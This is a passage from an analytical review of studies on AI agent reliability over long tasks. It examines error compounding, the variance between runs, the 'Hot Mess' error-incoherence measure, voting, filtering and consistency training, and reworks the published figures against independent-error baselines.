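where β₀ is the initial error rate and α sets how quickly the rate grows with N. If α is 1, this is the baseline. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.01, which is within the range they found for α, success is 77% at 100 positions, 23% at 200 and 0.3% at 300. The baseline with the same β₀ would give 90%, 82% and 74%. Three other curves with a sharp drop fitted about as well, so the data support the drop but not this particular formula.

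Hou and colleagues varied the length of the whole problem and did not measure errors by position, so their results don't show that errors at earlier positions affect later ones, as they conclude. A longer string may make every letter harder to find, including the first. Success would then fall faster than the baseline even if errors were independent and equally likely at every position within an answer, because the error rate would be higher for longer problems. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so adding one position to each made the full reply ten positions longer.

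### How Fast Do Agents Rot?

These experiments test repeated work without an environment for the agent to explore. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, included one task with such an environment, in which an agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and has to call a tool at each node to find the next. The other three tasks are tracking account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and editing a short string. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine mostly older models, from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3, on tasks of 2 to 32 steps.

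Testing nine models on four tasks gave 36 success curves. A geometric decline, the shape that independent errors predict, fitted best in 28 of them. A threshold curve, where success stays high up to a certain length and then drops, fitted best in the other eight. Mittal concludes that success follows a geometric law, but the comparison only shows that the geometric curve usually fitted better than a threshold or a straight line. It could still fit poorly.

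The task with tools is a poor match for a geometric decline. Three models still solved more than half of the 8-step chains. With independent errors, their success rate on 16-step chains should be the square of that rate:

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Baseline for 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

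All three fell below the baseline. The reported rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per rate, so the gap for DeepSeek-V3 could be chance, but the other two gaps are probably too large for that. Across all the tasks, 21% of runs contained a reply that the program couldn't parse as a valid action. Such runs became more common at greater lengths, which may explain part of the drop. A smaller Qwen model solved 7% of 4-step chains but 33% of 16-step chains, so the number of steps can't be the only factor in these results.

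Mittal also reports that the hazard rises within a run, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This fall isn't evidence of a rising hazard. Agents rarely recovered from an error, so average accuracy would fall even with a constant hazard, as more runs failed. For example, if an agent had a constant hazard of 3% per step and got every step wrong after its first error, its average accuracy over 30 steps would fall from 85% in the first third to 46% in the last.

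Mittal's forecasts for other benchmarks don't match the formula they are based on. Mittal uses an average per-step reliability of 61% and the geometric law to predict 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. But 0.61 to the eighth power is 2%, and at 100 steps the result is practically zero. Averaging separate predictions for very reliable and very unreliable agents could produce such a slow decline, but then no single reliability describes all the agents.

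In the three tasks without tools, success fell faster with task length when the model saw a shortened history. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.50 with the shortened history and by about 0.64 with the full one. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their shortened history always contained the one number the model needed. Shortening the history removes old errors, but it can also remove information that later steps depend on.

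### Tasks in four duration groups

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used more realistic tasks in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them equally into four groups by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (over 2 hours). Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. In the standard scaffold, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium and 50.5% on long ones, and was 52.1% on very long ones.

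The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. Between the short and very long groups, a score that gives partial credit for completed subtasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Human time is a poor guide to the number of steps in document processing, where some tasks take a person 45 to 60 minutes but require only four to eight tool calls. Software tasks of similar duration require 15 to 25.

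Khanal and colleagues claim that success falls faster than the independent-error baseline. They assume that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks four times as many, so a model's baseline is its short-task success rate squared or raised to the fourth power. They support the claim with two examples, Mistral Nemo on medium tasks and Qwen3 30B on long ones. The same calculation for all ten models gives a different picture:

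| Model | Short | Medium | Baseline, medium | Long | Baseline, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 86.3% | 84.8% | 74.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 88.2% | 78.8% | 77.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 81.8% | 77.7% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 78.8% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 65.3% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 52.5% | 54.3% | 62.6% | 29.5% |
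| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 55.8% | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Average | 76.3% | 59.8% | 62.1% | 50.5% | 45.6% |

Six of the ten models were below the baseline on medium tasks, one of them by only 0.2 points, but eight were above it on long tasks. Mistral Nemo, one of the two examples, was above the baseline on long tasks. The other example, Qwen3 30B, is uncertain because its baseline depends on its measured success rate on short tasks, which had a margin of error of 8.6 points. Its baseline for long tasks could be anywhere between about 20% and 51%, a range that includes its actual rate of 22.2%. If very long tasks had eight times as many steps as short ones, all ten models would be above the baseline on very long tasks.

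A success rate above the baseline doesn't show that errors are independent, because each length group contains different tasks. If the long tasks happen to be easy, they could hide compounding, and hard medium-length tasks could cause a drop that looks like compounding. Differences in difficulty within a group can also keep the average success rate above the baseline, as they can in time-horizon curves.

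Khanal and colleagues also report that the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. They interpret this as a sign that an agent's first error leads to others. But an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so the rise suggests that many of the longer tasks were harder from the start.

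### Errors that cluster

At a given average error rate, more runs finish without any error when errors cluster in some runs than when they are independent, so clustering makes success fall more slowly. Khanal and colleagues argue, plausibly, that errors do cluster because a confused agent tends to stay confused, but they mistakenly conclude that this makes success fall faster.

An agent with an average error rate of 5% per step makes an average of one error in a 20-step run. If every run has the same error rate and errors are independent, 36% of runs have no errors and succeed. If half the runs instead have an error rate of 10% and the other half have none, the average is still one error per run, but 12% of the first half and all of the second half succeed, or 56% of runs overall. At 40 steps, the success rate is 51% when errors are concentrated in half the runs and 13% when every run has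 the same error rate.

The same inequality that sets the lower limit on pass^k applies here. If the error rate e varies between runs but stays constant within each one, then

E[(1 − e)^T] ≥ (1 − E[e])^T

Khanal and colleagues correctly observe that clustering makes the number of errors vary more between runs. But if the average number of errors stays the same, more variation means more runs with many errors and also more runs with none, and only runs with no errors succeed.

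Self-conditioning is one way for errors to cluster. If each first error leads to several more, then at a given average error rate, fewer runs make a first error and more runs succeed. Success falls faster than the baseline only if the chance of a fatal error at each step either rises among runs that have not yet made one, as it did when Serval's model had more codes to remember, or is higher from the start in longer tasks. In the second case, the tasks differ in more than length.

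## Does the outcome become less predictable as tasks grow longer?

The predictability of an agent's results depends on how often repeated runs of the same task end differently. This can go up or down as the success rate falls. For example, if an agent fails every attempt at a task, its results are easy to predict.

### Pass-or-fail outcomes

The variance between runs of one task, p(1 − p), is zero if the agent always or never succeeds and largest when its chance of success, p, is 50%. The same holds for the chance that two runs end differently, which is twice the variance. Under the independent-error baseline, p is (1 − e)^T, so the variance at length T is

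V(T) = (1 − e)^T × (1 − (1 − e)^T)

With an error rate of 1% per step, this gives:

| Steps | Success rate | Variance | Chance that two runs end differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 | 17% |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.12 | 23% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 1% |

The variance at first grows almost in proportion to length. It peaks after about (ln 2)/e steps, which is 69 here, and then falls as more of the runs fail. Every step in this example carries the same risk, so growing variance alone is not evidence that errors compound.

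Compounding can even make outcomes more predictable. In an earlier example, an agent's error rate rose from 1% to 3% over 200 steps, and its success rate was 22% at 100 steps and 2% at 200. The variance of its outcome is therefore 0.17 at 100 steps and 0.02 at 200, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for the baseline.

Whether outcomes become more or less predictable also depends on the agent's error rate. For an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step, the variance peaks at about 693 steps. Between 69 and 200 steps, this agent's variance rises from 0.06 to 0.15, while that of the agent with the 1% error rate falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

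### The Variance Amplification Factor

Khanal and colleagues expected long tasks to make outcomes much more variable for every model. They measured this with the Variance Amplification Factor (VAF), the variance of success on long and very long tasks divided by the variance on short and medium ones. The VAF ranged from 0.26 to 2.60 across models. The four strongest models had the highest values, so Khanal and colleagues concluded that a high VAF is a sign of capability rather than instability.

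They correctly attribute the pattern to weak models nearly always failing on long tasks, which leaves little variance. But this explanation also implies that the success rates alone should predict the VAF. The last column below, which isn't in their paper, gives that prediction. It divides p(1 − p) for the longer tasks by p(1 − p) for the shorter ones, where p is the model's average success rate on those tasks.

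| Model | Success, short and medium | Success, long and very long | Reported VAF | Ratio of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
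| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The ratio is within about 6% of the reported VAF for five models and differs from it by 10 to 31% for the other five. All ten ratios lie inside the 95% confidence intervals that Khanal and colleagues give. The VAF therefore adds little information beyond the average success rates.

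The VAF also may not measure disagreement between runs. Khanal and colleagues describe it as run-to-run variability, but their definition uses the variance across tasks. An agent that always solved the same 94% of short tasks and the same 83% of long ones would have no disagreement between runs, yet its VAF would be 0.141/0.056, or 2.5, as high as those of the strongest models in the study.

Khanal and colleagues advise users to prefer models with both a high success rate on long tasks and a high VAF. Preferring a high VAF can be harmful. If the imaginary agent's success rate on long tasks rose from 83% to 93%, its VAF would fall to about 1.2. If its success rate fell to 50%, its VAF would rise to 4.4.

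Khanal and colleagues' theoretical argument for growing variance also has a flaw. They say that if errors are independent and each step has probability e of an error, the variance over T steps scales as eT(1 − e)^(T−1) and peaks at 1/e steps. But this expression is the probability of exactly one error in T steps. With e = 1%, it reaches 0.37 at 100 steps, while the variance of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.25.

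### Can short tasks predict long ones?

Models that score about the same on short tasks can score very differently on long ones. In the same study, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.8% and 74.7% on short tasks. On very long tasks they scored 34.3% and 54.5%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

Most of that gap came from web research, where Llama solved 68.2% of long and very long tasks and Qwen solved 27.3%. In software engineering, both solved about 12%. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks but came fourth on very long ones. Its success rate also varied by kind of work, with 90.9% in document processing and 50.0% in web research. A single success rate on short tasks averages over these differences, so it can be a poor predictor of success on long tasks even if errors within each kind of work are independent.

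### Do long runs become erratic?

Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their detector calculates the entropy of the mix of tools an agent used in its last five calls. The entropy is 0 if the agent used only one tool, and higher the more evenly it used several. A meltdown begins when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its runs on very long tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while no other model exceeded 4%. They interpret this as a paradox in which the best models pursue ambitious strategies that sometimes get out of control.

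Varied tool use is a simpler explanation than collapse for the best models' high rates, and currently just as likely. A window with three different tools has an entropy of at most log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, which is too low to trigger the detector, so it responds only to windows with at least four. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests has used four tools, which is ordinary good practice in software work. An agent stuck in a loop rereading one file has an entropy of 0, so the detector misses it. Khanal and colleagues have not yet measured how well the detector agrees with human labels, which could help tell the two explanations apart.

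### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Of two agents with the same success rate, one may give the same wrong answer every time and the other a different answer on each run. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures which kind of failure dominates as models reason longer and take more actions. The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, wanted to know whether future AI systems' failures will look like accidents or like the systems are consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

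They divide a model's error on each question into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average response and the correct one, and variance is the spread of responses around that average. Variance divided by total error is called the error-incoherence, or more plainly the variance share. The share is 0 if every run makes the same error, and it approaches 1 when the errors cancel out on average.

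Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A. A model that always chooses B has a variance share of 0. If it chooses A half the time and B half the time, the share is 1/2 under the squared-error version of the measure. If it chooses B, C and D equally often, the share is 1/3, even though it is never right. The variance share therefore includes switching between wrong answers, which does not affect a pass-or-fail score.

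Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They took questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and agent tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They sampled each question or task at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each set, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt.

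Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions the agent took, and divided them into equal groups. In all settings, variance made up a larger share of the error in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions. They say their most robust finding is that variance dominates errors on long tasks.

In one set of questions, models described in their own words how they would react to events such as being shut down. These questions had no correct answer, so the researchers converted the responses into numerical vectors and measured their spread, which usually grew with reasoning length. But two responses with the same meaning can have different vectors because they are worded differently, so the spread reflects differences in wording as well as in substance.

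### What the variance share measures on software tasks

On SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues applied the formula to each unit test separately. If a run passes a test with probability p, then

Error = 1 − p

Bias² = (1 − p)²

Variance = p(1 − p)

The variance share for one test is therefore p, the pass rate. Over many tests, it is the sum of p(1 − p) divided by the sum of 1 − p. This ratio is the chance that a second run passes a test that the first run failed, although the paper doesn't spell this out.

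If all tasks were equally hard and errors were independent, this share would fall as tasks got longer. With an error rate of 1% per step, it would be 90% at 10 steps, 50% at 69 steps and 13% at 200 steps. The measured rise therefore can't come from independent errors on equally hard tasks.

A rising variance share doesn't show that errors compound, because it can also come from independent errors on tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose that 5% of tasks are impossible for the agent at every length, perhaps because the description leaves out something the tests require. On the remaining tasks, each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, however long the task is. At one step, most failures are on the impossible tasks, and the variance share is 16%. It rises to 58% at 10 steps and 63% at 20, as random errors become the main cause of failure, and then falls to 45% at 69 steps and 13% at 200.

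Success rates may explain the results for o3-mini, which had the lowest variance share on SWE-bench but the steepest rise in that share with the number of actions. Unlike the other models, it succeeded more often on tasks where it took more actions. Since the variance share for a single test equals the pass rate, a rising success rate would by itself tend to raise the share.

### Longer and shorter attempts at the same question

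Sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, and accuracy did fall in the groups with longer reasoning. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared a model's attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median reasoning length and calculated the variance share for each half. On SWE-bench, they split each task's runs by the number of actions.

The longer halves had a clearly higher variance share on both benchmarks, while their average accuracy was similar to that of the shorter halves. Both halves contain attempts at the same questions, so the difference can't come from longer attempts being concentrated on harder questions. The similar accuracy also makes it unlikely that the longer halves contain more failures.

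For unit tests, the variance share depends only on each test's pass rate, so some pass rates must have differed between the two halves, even though their average stayed about the same. For example, shorter runs might always pass one test and never pass another, while longer runs pass each of them half the time. Both groups then pass half the tests on average, but the variance share is 0 for the shorter runs and 50% for the longer ones.

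The comparison can't show that length causes the inconsistency, because the researchers didn't choose which runs would be long. A run that starts in an unusual direction may need more steps and also end with an unusual result. The early choice would then cause both the extra length and the unusual result, without the later steps adding to the inconsistency.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this doubt. Hägele and colleagues raised the setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. On GPQA, accuracy improved, and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning alone made answers inconsistent, the share should have risen. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a higher setting gives a model more room to backtrack and correct errors. But providers don't publish how the setting works, so it may change more than the length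 of the reasoning. No comparable experiment forced agents to take more actions.

### Objections and replies

The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but explains the comparison within questions differently. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two options, while a long argument can support more. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. This is plausible for multiple-choice questions. It applies less directly to SWE-bench, which has no list of options, although a longer run can also try a wider range of changes.

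In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects mainly to the word "incoherence" and to the conclusions about future AI. The measure is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can be high for a model that hardly ever fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has almost no error, but its variance share is close to 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has a variance share of 0. Neither value indicates how well the model pursues a goal.

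This objection matters for agents too. Predicting how often two runs will disagree requires the variance itself, because its share of the error can rise while the variance falls. If an improvement removes consistent errors faster than random ones, the agent fails less often and its runs agree more, but a larger part of the remaining error is random.

A member of the research team replied in the comments that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and its summary distinguishes the type of error from the error rate. RobertM also criticised the claim that larger models are often more incoherent, because most of the experiments showed the opposite or no clear trend. The revised summary describes the relationship with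 model size as inconsistent. RobertM did not dispute the finding about length, and wrote that the paper could have honestly reported it.

The variance share was not certain to rise, because mistakes can be consistent. If a task becomes so hard that every run fails in the same way, the share is 0. One commenter on that post considered the finding trivial, since models make more mistakes on complex tasks, but the commenter counted all mistakes as variance.

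A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the variance share combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose wrongly. The post predicts that the first cause dominates in long runs, and proposes testing this by restoring the forgotten information just before the decision and checking whether the agent then chooses correctly. That would be a fork with one change, so it would also need control forks. The post reports no results. An agent that understands the situation and still chooses wrongly seems more likely to fail the same way every time, which would count as bias.

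### When only the number of steps changes

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues varied length without changing the task. They trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each model predicted a step from its current position, then predicted the next step from the position that resulted, for 2,048 steps. The models could therefore drift into positions they had not seen in training, as in imitation learning.

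The share of error due to variance rose with the number of steps for all model sizes, though it levelled off earlier for the smallest models, which stalled partway. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

The variance in these results was calculated across 4,096 different starting positions, with the models always choosing the highest-scoring token. It therefore measures how much the end point depends on the start, not how much repeated runs of an agent from the same state differ. The environment also consisted only of addition, so it could not return an error message that would help a model recover.

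### What would count as excess variance?

A pass-or-fail result can't show more variance than p(1 − p), so excess variance can only appear in a graded score, such as the fraction of steps completed correctly or the profit from running a business. Suppose a task has T equally weighted steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The variance of its score across runs is then

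q(1 − q)/T

If each step succeeds independently with probability q, the share of steps that succeed varies less between runs as the task grows longer, because good and bad luck average out. With q = 90%, the standard deviation of this share is 9 percentage points over 10 steps and 3 points over 100. Excess variance is any spread between runs of the same task beyond what independent steps would produce.

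If some runs are better than others throughout, the spread stops shrinking. For instance, if half the runs get every step right and the other half only 80% of them, the average is still 90%, but the standard deviation over 100 steps is about 10 points instead of 3. In general, if results at any two steps have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

q(1 − q)/T × (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is 0.11, a weak correlation, but it multiplies the variance at 100 steps by 12.

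Excess variance shows that errors have lasting effects or that runs differ in quality, but it doesn't show that the risk of an error grows. Suppose each step has a constant 1% chance of an error that ends all further progress, and the score is the fraction of steps completed before that error:

| Steps | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation if steps were independent |
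|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 19 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 63% | 36 points | 5 points |
| 500 | 20% | 19 points | 2 points |

The spread is far above the independent value at every length, even though the hazard never changes. To show that the hazard grows, a researcher would also have to measure it directly or compare the spread with this second baseline.

The averages published by Khanal and colleagues suggest that errors within a run may be related. On very long tasks, 53% of runs succeeded fully, and the average partial-credit score, which covers three to six subtasks per task, was 0.59. Successful runs account for 0.53 of that score, so the 47% of runs that failed received only about 13% of the available credit on average. If a task had four equal subtasks and the agent completed each independently with probability 0.59, only 12% of runs would succeed fully, compared with the observed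 53%.

Runs therefore tended to succeed or fail almost completely, but differences between tasks and models could also produce this pattern. If strong models complete nearly everything and weak ones nearly nothing, the combined results look the same even when each model's runs agree perfectly. Comparing the partial scores of repeated runs by the same model on the same task would remove these differences. The pattern is also not specific to long tasks, since failed runs on short tasks also earned only about 20% of the credit.

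The software results from Hägele and colleagues can't settle this either, even though their score gives credit for individual tests. They calculated the variance of each test separately and then averaged, which ignores whether tests fail together. If two tests each pass in half the runs, their measure is the same whether the tests pass and fail together or independently, but the variance of a run's total score is twice as large when they pass and fail together. Unit tests also don't correspond to steps in a task, since one syntax error can make all of them fail. Testing this directly would require a score for each stage of a task, repeated runs of the same task, and versions of that task with different numbers of stages.

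## What makes repeated runs more alike, and does that make agents better?

Operators can try to make an agent's runs more alike by changing its settings, combining several runs, training it differently, or checking its actions. More consistent runs aren't necessarily better, because an agent can become more consistent by failing the same way every time.

### Lowering the temperature

The simplest way to try to make runs more alike is to set the temperature to 0. Bjarnason and colleagues compared this with the temperature that each model's developers recommend, which is 1.0 for DeepSWE, 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and 0.2 for Devstral 2. The standard deviations below are across ten complete passes through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

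| Agent | Success, recommended temperature | Success, temperature 0 | Standard deviation, recommended | Standard deviation, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, minimal scaffold | 31.4% | 20.4% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 19.2% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 22.3% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Devstral 2, minimal scaffold | 63.5% | 63.8% | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
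| Devstral 2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 35.4% | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |

At temperature 0, DeepSWE's score fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, far more than chance could explain, while Devstral 2's hardly changed. None of the standard deviations fell, though they would have dropped towards zero if runs of the same task had ended alike. Each standard deviation is a rough estimate from only ten scores, so a small gain in agreement between runs could have been missed.

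Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE solve problems. Alternatively, a model tuned for a temperature of 1.0 may work badly when it must always take the highest-scoring token, for example because it gets stuck repeating itself. The size of the temperature change may also matter, since Devstral 2's temperature only dropped from 0.2 to 0. Reading the failed runs at temperature 0 would help separate these explanations.

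On Mehta's much shorter search tasks, temperature 0 did make the agents' actions more alike, but accuracy barely changed for the four main models. Lowering the temperature can therefore make runs more alike without affecting how often they succeed, and it can also change the success rate with no visible gain in agreement.

### Voting and filtering

Operators can also combine an agent's runs without changing the agent. In a majority vote, the agent answers a question three times and the system uses the most common answer. In filtering, also called selective prediction, the system answers only if all three runs agree and otherwise passes the question to a person. Mehta simulated both by repeatedly drawing three of the ten recorded runs for each of the 200 HotpotQA questions.

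| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two points. To see why, suppose that a run answers a question correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The average gain from a vote of three is then

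E[p(1 − p)(2p − 1)]

Voting doesn't change accuracy on questions that the agent always or never gets right. On other questions, it helps if the agent is right more than half the time and hurts if it is right less than half the time, because the wrong answer then usually wins. If every question had been equally hard for Claude, a vote would have raised its accuracy from 81.5% to about 91%. The actual gain was 0.7 points, which means that most of Claude's errors were on questions it usually got wrong.

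Mehta calls a question consistent-wrong if the majority answer is wrong and the ten runs used at most two different action sequences. Between 5.5% and 10% of questions were consistent-wrong, depending on the model. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, which fits with Llama gaining the most from voting.

Answering only when repeated runs agree can remove errors that voting leaves in, but it doesn't remove the errors an agent makes every time. Imagine 100 questions, of which an agent always answers 60 correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to 10. On the other 30, it picks at random between the correct answer and one wrong answer. On average, a single run gets 75% right, and so does a majority vote of three runs. If all three runs must agree, the system answers about 78 questions and gets 82% of them right. It declines most of the 30 uncertain questions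 but still answers the 10 it always gets wrong, which make up most of the remaining errors. A stricter rule would still let those 10 through. When Mehta required all five runs to agree, GPT-5 reached 90.2% accuracy but answered only 48% of the questions.

Filtering also discards many correct answers. With filtering, the Claude system answered 54% of all questions correctly, compared with 82% when it always answered. Based on Mehta's figures, the majority answer would have been right on 62 to 73% of the questions left unanswered because of the filter, depending on the model. The method therefore makes sense only if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

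For Gemini, agreement between answers was almost no guide to whether they were right. Agreement between actions was a much better one, since Gemini was right on 86.5% of the 122 questions where ten runs produced at most two different sequences of actions. An agent's stated confidence seems to be a poor substitute for either kind of agreement. In a test of Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, stated confidence predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement between runs.

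Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early wrong actions that commit an agent to a wrong path. Mehta contrasts these gains with the 5 to 17 points gained when models vote on single replies, but the two results come from different models and questions, so the agent loop may not explain the difference. The scoring rule also created some of the apparent errors, since about 30% of the consistent answers it marked wrong on the hard questions were correct.

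These agents could only read documents, so running them three times did no harm. Three runs of a refund agent could issue the same refund three times unless each run works on its own copy of the database. Voting is also harder for software agents because two patches can differ in every line and still do the same thing.

### Rewarding agreement during training

Abichandani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to act more alike across runs. They penalized Recursive Semantic Divergence, their discounted sum of disagreements between two runs' actions. The reward did not include task success.

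They compared this with two other rewards for consistency. One favoured confidence in each token (low token entropy), and the other favoured sampled replies with the same meaning (low semantic entropy). A fourth version of the model learned by imitating expert runs, with no reward for consistency. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ToolSandbox were:

| Training | Divergence score | pass^1 | pass^3 |
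|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Low token entropy | 0.400 | 21.9% | 19.4% |
| Low semantic entropy | 0.440 | 23.4% | 23.2% |
| Low Recursive Semantic Divergence | 0.317 | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Imitation of expert runs | 0.664 | 31.2% | 28.8% |

All three rewards for consistency made the runs more alike and lowered pass^1. Imitating experts left the runs about as varied as before and gave the highest pass^1. But the fall from 29.7% to 25.0% is only three runs out of 64. Abichandani and colleagues calculated pass^3 only on tasks where every version of the model made some progress, so it can't be compared with pass^1 and can exceed it, as it does in one row.

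Training the same model against divergence did not reduce its divergence on the airline tasks of τ²-bench (0.873 before and 0.875 after). The smaller 3-billion-parameter model's pass^1 rose from 14.1% to 18.8% on ToolSandbox (three more successful runs out of 64) and from 9.4% to 15.6% on τ²-bench (four more out of 64).

The paper's main claim is about partial progress through a task. Average final progress rose in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the relative variation in how quickly runs made progress fell in seven of them, by up to 50.5%. Because this variation is measured relative to the mean, it falls when the agent makes more progress, even if its runs differ as much as before.

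Multiplying the published averages gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For the 3-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, relative variation fell by 31%, but the standard deviation fell only from about 0.26 to 0.25. In four tests of newer Qwen3.5 models, the standard deviation fell by about 12% in one and changed by less than 5% in the other three. Much of the reported gain in consistency in these tests therefore reflects better average performance.

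Abichandani and colleagues also describe a task on which training made the 7-billion-parameter model's runs more alike because more of them failed. Average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, which matches three successes in eight runs before training and one after. An agent that always gave the same useless reply would have a perfect divergence score. Abichandani and colleagues think their models avoided this because training started from a fairly competent agent, and they suggest that weaker agents would also need a reward for correctness. However, when they added a reward for progress, consistency fell and success rates showed no clear trend.

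### Checking actions

The training method in *CAST* aims to prevent wrong actions rather than reward agreement between runs. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B five times on each of 500 retail tasks from τ-bench. Larger models then labelled every action as valid or invalid, checking for invented information, policy violations and wrong tools. These models had access to information that the agent lacked, such as the correct sequence of actions. A small critic model learned to make the same judgements using only the information available to the agent at each step.

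Next, the critic checked proposed actions in new runs before the agent carried them out. The researchers fine-tuned small agents on the checked runs that succeeded and compared them with agents fine-tuned on successful runs that no critic had checked. The last column shows the chance that three more runs succeed after one success.

| Model | Training | pass^1, retail | pass^4, retail | pass^4 / pass^1 |
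|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 7.2% | 6.1% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | Successful runs | 27.6% | 12.2% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | Successful checked runs | 26.1% | 16.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.1% | 5.2% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | Successful runs | 27.6% | 12.2% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | Successful checked runs | 30.0% | 14.8% | 0.49 |

Most of the improvement in pass^1 came from training on successful runs, with or without a critic. The critic mainly improved repeatability. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it raised pass^4 by 4.3 points, or about five more of the 115 tasks solved every time, while pass^1 fell by 1.5 points. The untrained version's ratio is high because it solved very few tasks at all.

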